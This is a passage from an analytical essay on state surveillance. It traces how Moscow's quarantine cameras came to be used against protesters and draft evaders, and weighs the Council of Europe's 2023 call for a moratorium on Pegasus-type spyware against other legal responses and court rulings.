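### What happened to the data and the cameras

In the decentralised design that Troncoso and colleagues proposed, phones and the server delete data after 14 days, and the system winds down once people stop using it. Aszodi and colleagues found that by May 2021 most EU governments had quietly stopped promoting their apps, and Slovakia's had vanished from the app stores. They knew of no government that had used tracing data to harass its critics. The NHS app closed in April 2023. There appears to have been no Europe-wide audit of whether authorities deleted the data they held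 centrally, and Poland's six-year rule would have let the government keep quarantine records from spring 2020 until 2026.

Police may seek to use data stored on a central server. Singapore's authorities announced that police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, according to *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021), a paper on tracing protocols. The Associated Press later found that police in many parts of the world were reusing pandemic data and tools, as summarised in Biometric Update's *Biometrics among pandemic data authorities are using to ramp up surveillance*.

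Moscow police did use the quarantine cameras for other purposes, as Mijatović had feared, but facial recognition was in use there before the pandemic. The city connected more than 3,000 cameras to facial recognition in 2017, and the authorities tested it on a large scale at the 2018 World Cup, according to *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a report by the Russian rights monitor OVD-Info. The arrest in *Glukhin v. Russia* also predates the pandemic. In March 2020 Moscow's police chief claimed the system had identified 200 people breaking quarantine, and Human Rights Watch's *Moscow Silently Expands Surveillance of Citizens* (2020) warned, a month before Mijatović did, that the expanded surveillance might not end with the pandemic.

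OVD-Info found the same video-search system mentioned in court rulings on breaches of health rules in 2020 and on protests in 2021. It counted at least 454 people whom police detained in 2021 after a protest had ended, 363 of them in connection with a single day of rallies for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The figures do not show that quarantine enforcement led to these detentions, since police might have made them without the pandemic, but they do support Mijatović's complaint about missing guarantees. Bacchi (2021) reported that the authorities replied that the cameras identify people who have committed crimes. This offers little reassurance because Russia punishes peaceful protest.

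After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police began to stop people before they could protest. Masri's Reuters investigation, *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, cites OVD-Info's count of at least 141 preventive detentions that year. Masri interviewed 29 people stopped in the Moscow metro, and 28 understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. One man was stopped on his way to the theatre with his wife and children.

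That autumn the police also used the cameras to find men avoiding mobilisation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). By October 2025 they were detaining men who had merely appealed against their conscription orders, according to a Russian rights group cited in The Moscow Times's *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025). The group's head said that when a man goes to court, the enlistment office flags him in government databases as if he were a draft dodger, and police can detain him when a camera recognises him.

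## Pegasus and the 2023 call for a spyware moratorium

Pegasus is spyware for mobile phones that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Its operators can read encrypted messages, copy photos, track the phone's location, and turn on the camera or microphone to record people nearby, according to *Preliminary Remarks on Modern Spyware* (2022) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog.

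Early versions of Pegasus needed the target to open a link. Later ones are zero-click spyware, which takes over a phone without its owner doing anything. In 2019 WhatsApp revealed that a call through its app could install Pegasus even if nobody answered, as Omtzigt recounts in *Pegasus and similar spyware and secret state surveillance* (2023), a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Unlike a wiretap, which records only calls made after it starts, Pegasus also gives access to the messages, photos and passwords already on the phone.

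### What the leaked list proves

In July 2021, 17 media organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Reporters identified the owners of over 1,000 of them, including at least 188 journalists, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters that took part. The reporters believed NSO's clients had selected the numbers for targeting. They could not establish who compiled the list or how it was used, and a number's presence on the list does not mean the phone was infected.

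The best evidence comes from Amnesty International, whose technical laboratory examined 67 of the phones. It found successful infections on 23 and signs of an attempt on 14, while the other 30 tests were inconclusive. On the 27 phones where researchers could compare times, they found 84 traces of Pegasus that closely matched when the number appeared on the list, 59 of them within 20 minutes and 15 within one minute. These matches are very hard to explain if the list was unrelated to Pegasus.

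The people whose phones Amnesty examined may have been likely targets to begin with, as Zero Day's *The NSO "Surveillance List"* points out, so the results do not show that more than half of the 50,000 phones were targets.

NSO denied that this was a list of targets. Its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said the company had 45 clients with about 100 targets each per year. At that rate, reaching 50,000 would take eleven years, which is a good reason to doubt that the list records infections. NSO suggested that the numbers came from a lookup service, which asks a mobile network whether a phone is active and roughly where it is. But an attacker can also use such a lookup to prepare an attack, and a source told the reporters that Pegasus had lookups built in. So NSO may be right about where the data came from, and the list may still show whom its clients were considering as targets.

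Hulio also said that NSO does not know whom its clients target, yet he said that none of the 37 phones had been a Pegasus target. He explained that clients must hand over their logs when NSO investigates misuse. Zero Day notes that it is unclear whether a client could alter the logs first.

### The argument of January 2023

Mijatović responded on 27 January 2023 with a Human Rights Comment, *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights*. The people whose phones Pegasus had infected included Khadija Ismayilova, an Azerbaijani human rights defender with whom Mijatović's office had long worked.

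Mijatović first concedes that governments have a duty to keep people safe, and that sophisticated surveillance technology may be necessary for that in a democratic society. The technology must still pass the Convention test, and she applies each part of that test to Pegasus.

A law on secret surveillance must specify the offences and people it covers, how long the surveillance may last and what happens to the data. Mijatović argues that Pegasus cannot stay within such limits, because it affects the target's entire surroundings and cannot be restricted to one person or period. This makes meaningful supervision practically impossible both before and after the surveillance, presumably because a judge cannot tell what the software will collect. Victims seldom find out they were targeted, so they may also have no effective remedy. She concludes that lawful use of Pegasus is "virtually unimaginable",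 even under good legislation.

This is an unusual use of the legality condition, which normally concerns the quality of the law, not the tool. The point about bystanders would also rule out ordinary phone taps, which courts allow even though they record anyone who calls the suspect. The point about time is stronger. A house search also turns up old letters, but the owner usually knows about the search and can challenge it. Pegasus combines the breadth of a house search with the secrecy of a tap, and the Strasbourg court developed its safeguards for taps with narrower surveillance in mind.

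On the second condition, a legitimate aim, Mijatović relies on evidence of abuse. Governments had said little about the crimes that spyware had prevented, while inquiries kept finding journalists, activists and opposition leaders among the targets. She infers that states often use national security as a pretext for spying on their critics. The known cases cannot show how often this happens because, as OCCRP acknowledges, criminals' phone numbers are harder to identify than those of reporters and politicians. Governments hold the missing information, but she complains that they had not cooperated with the inquiries.

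On necessity, she reads the Court as allowing secret surveillance devices only against an aggravated threat, and only when ordinary methods have failed in the specific case. Because Pegasus intrudes so deeply on the target and on others, she finds it "difficult to imagine a scenario" in which its use would be proportionate. She also points to the chilling effect on people who are not targets, such as sources who stop talking to journalists.

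Mijatović asked governments to impose "a strict moratorium" on Pegasus and other highly intrusive zero-click spyware, covering its use as well as its sale, transfer and export. She also urged them to adopt a precise legal framework for modern surveillance technology, with review by judges and parliaments before and after use, and effective redress for victims.

The term "zero-click" describes how spyware enters a phone, not what it does there. Predator, a rival to Pegasus, needs the victim to open a link, but once installed on the phone of the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis, it gave its operator access to his messages, camera and microphone, according to Rijtano (2026) in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*. Mijatović names Predator alongside Pegasus, and her reasons apply equally to both, but a government could say that her moratorium does not cover Predator. EDRi's *Spyware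 and state abuse* (2025) avoids this problem by defining spyware mainly by what it does, which is to infiltrate a device covertly and allow remote monitoring or control.

### Why a moratorium and not a ban?

A moratorium looks too weak if lawful use is virtually unimaginable, because it makes sense only if some change could make use lawful. Better legislation cannot be enough, since Mijatović says supervision would fail even under precise and comprehensive laws.

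The software could change, however. According to Omtzigt, Germany's federal police reportedly bought a modified Pegasus that intercepts only live communications. A court could limit the use of that version to a set period, though it would still record everyone the target talks to. Mijatović does not mention limited versions. Perhaps she meant states to legislate for other tools while Pegasus stayed switched off, in which case her moratorium is in effect a ban on Pegasus. Or she may have called for a moratorium because governments were less likely to reject it outright. Either way, her reasoning supports a ban on Pegasus as NSO usually sells it.

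The EDPS asked for a ban on developing and deploying spyware with the capability of Pegasus in the EU. It argued that the intrusion is so severe that it deprives people of their privacy altogether, which no aim can make proportionate. But the EDPS also accepted in the same paper that using some features of Pegasus, with others switched off, might be proportionate in a case such as an imminent terrorist attack, and it listed safeguards for exceptional use. Mijatović makes no exception while the moratorium lasts, so her moratorium could restrict police more in the short term than the EDPS's ban.

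Eight UN experts had called in August 2021 for a moratorium only on the sale and transfer of spyware, as UN News' *Spyware* reports. This would have let governments that already owned Pegasus keep using it. ICJ's *States must implement an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2021), a letter from the International Commission of Jurists and 155 other organisations, asked states to suspend use as well. Mijatović's call also covered use, which mattered in practice in Europe because NSO had sold Pegasus in at least 14 EU countries.

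Pieter Omtzigt, the Dutch politician who wrote the Assembly's report, tended to agree with Mijatović about proportionality. But the draft resolution in his report would allow Pegasus-type spyware as a last resort, against a serious threat to national security or a specific serious crime, and only against the suspect. Under the draft, a state should refrain from using such tools until the Venice Commission had assessed its law and practice. This improves on Mijatović's proposal in one respect, because she did not say who would decide that the moratorium could end, while the draft names a body to carry out the assessment. The Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in October 2023.

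The European Parliament was more lenient. In June 2023 it recommended that EU states be allowed to keep using spyware if they met four conditions by the end of the year, including investigating past abuses and bringing their laws into line with European case-law.

Some campaigners reject a legal framework. The SHARE Foundation (2025), a digital rights group in Serbia, argues that any law specific to spyware, short of a total ban, would allow broad exceptions and so legalise its use in practice. The risk is real, but many states already use spyware under vague general powers. A law with a closed list of crimes would at least give courts limits to enforce.

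### The case for hacking under a warrant

Police and security services have a serious reason for wanting these tools. Many suspects use encrypted messaging, which makes the data from an ordinary tap unreadable. Hacking one suspect's phone gets round the encryption without forcing companies to weaken it for everyone. NSO compares Pegasus to a traditional wiretap on already identified suspects, and says it has helped prevent terrorist attacks and rescue kidnapped children. The company also says that clients must promise to use it only against serious crime and terrorism, and that Israel's defence ministry must license each export.

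The Netherlands offers better evidence than NSO's own claims. A justice ministry research centre found that police had used a hacking power in 26 criminal investigations between March 2019 and March 2021, including murder, drugs and terrorism cases. The figures, which appear in a country survey for the Venice Commission's *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation of spyware*, suggest that a state can limit hacking to a small number of cases. The Dutch intelligence service also reportedly used Pegasus to help the police find Ridouan Taghi, the prime suspect in several murders.

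Mijatović could answer with the case of Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish senator who ran the opposition's campaign in the 2019 elections. Pegasus attacked his phone 33 times between April and October that year, and state television broadcast messages stolen from it. Poland's government said that judges had authorised every operation of this kind. But Omtzigt reports that, according to Brejza, the court approved the surveillance without knowing it involved Pegasus. A warrant offers little protection if the judge does not know what it permits. In Hungary, the data protection authority found that the security service had always used Pegasus lawfully, but the authority's reasoning will stay classified until 2050.

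A defender of targeted use would reply that Poland and Hungary had poor oversight and should adopt the Dutch system. Mijatović's argument implies that even good oversight would fail with Pegasus. The 26 investigations do not show which view is right, because Dutch law also covers methods narrower than taking over a whole phone and sets different conditions for each, as Tošić (2026) explains in *The Negation of Human Rights Under the Pretext of "Security"*.

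She could add that spyware also harms people who are not suspects. Pegasus depends on security flaws that phone makers have not repaired, and the same flaws leave everyone else's phone open to attack. A government that buys spyware has an interest in keeping such flaws secret. EDRi goes too far, however, in concluding that spyware is no more targeted than a back door built into encrypted apps, because a back door weakens every user's security by design.

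National constitutional courts have taken a middle position. Austria's constitutional court struck down a law on police spyware in 2019, partly because the software would have affected many people with no connection to the suspect, according to the Venice Commission survey. The court also objected that the law did not limit spyware to sufficiently serious crimes. Parliament could correct that flaw, and in July 2025 it passed a new law for the security services. In August 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published a ruling that bars police from using spyware to intercept communications when the offence carries a maximum sentence of three years or less. Neither court ruled out lawful use of spyware, but they were not judging Pegasus with all its features.

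### Is spyware an AI question?

Mijatović's Comment never mentions AI. Pegasus gets into phones through software flaws, which does not require machine learning. Yet four months later, she used spyware as an example of slow responses in her follow-up Recommendation on AI.

The Council of Europe text does not explain the connection, except to say that states are slow to act, particularly when powerful private companies develop and deploy the technology. Spyware is a fair example of this slowness, though it is doubtful that it counts as AI. Calling it AI would make little difference, because the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both make broad exceptions for national security, which governments usually cite to defend spyware.

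### What governments did next

No Council of Europe member state appears to have adopted the moratorium. In 2022, Costa Rica became the first country to call for a moratorium (Amnesty International, 2022). In March 2023, President Biden restricted US agencies' use of commercial spyware but did not suspend it altogether.

The Venice Commission's report, adopted in December 2024, recommends safeguards for the use of spyware, and so accepts that lawful use is possible. The Pall Mall Process, a series of international talks on commercial hacking tools that Britain and France began in February 2024, rests on the same assumption. More than twenty states endorsed its voluntary code of practice in April 2025. Precision is one of the code's principles, but Mijatović says a tool like Pegasus can never be precise.

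EU law is stricter for journalists. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has prohibited states from installing spyware on the devices of journalists and people connected with them, subject to exceptions. EPRS (2024), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes this as explicit protection. According to heise online's *EU Commission*, member states had fought for looser rules and the result was a compromise. Authorities may still use spyware to investigate listed serious crimes if milder measures would not be enough, normally with prior approval from a judge or independent body. The Act does not protect activists or opposition politicians who have no link to the media.

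The European Commission was reportedly drafting general safeguards in 2024. Popa (2026) reports in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* that campaigners were still demanding action in July 2026, after it emerged that a member of the European Parliament's Pegasus inquiry had been hacked with the spyware while investigating it.

Export controls have had some effect. The United States blacklisted NSO in November 2021, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy spyware from 102 to 37. But NSO is a small part of the market, which *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes as 435 connected entities in 42 countries. Mijatović had complained that companies sold spyware to the highest bidder, often without a proper export licence, and cited a delivery of Predator to a Sudanese militia.

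Courts have done more than governments to curb spyware, mostly in cases against companies. In May 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking its users. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator. They face up to eight years in prison, but Koukakis had waited almost five years for the ruling, Rijtano reports.

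Victims have also made progress against states. Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain cannot claim immunity from a spyware suit brought by exiled dissidents (Pundyk, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*). In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Polish surveillance law lacked adequate safeguards, but did not rule on any particular use of Pegasus.

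Researchers are still finding new infections. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. The hack was one of the attacks that the SHARE Foundation called the biggest wave of spyware surveillance in Serbia yet, according to Starks (2026) in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*.

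Poland's government changed in December 2023. Prosecutors there have charged nine people in their investigation of the surveillance, Starks reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (2026). Tusk alleged in December 2026 that NSO had full access to the data that Pegasus collected in Poland. NSO has long denied such access. If Tusk is right, Polish judges were authorising surveillance whose results a foreign company could read, and no warrant could have controlled what the company did with them.
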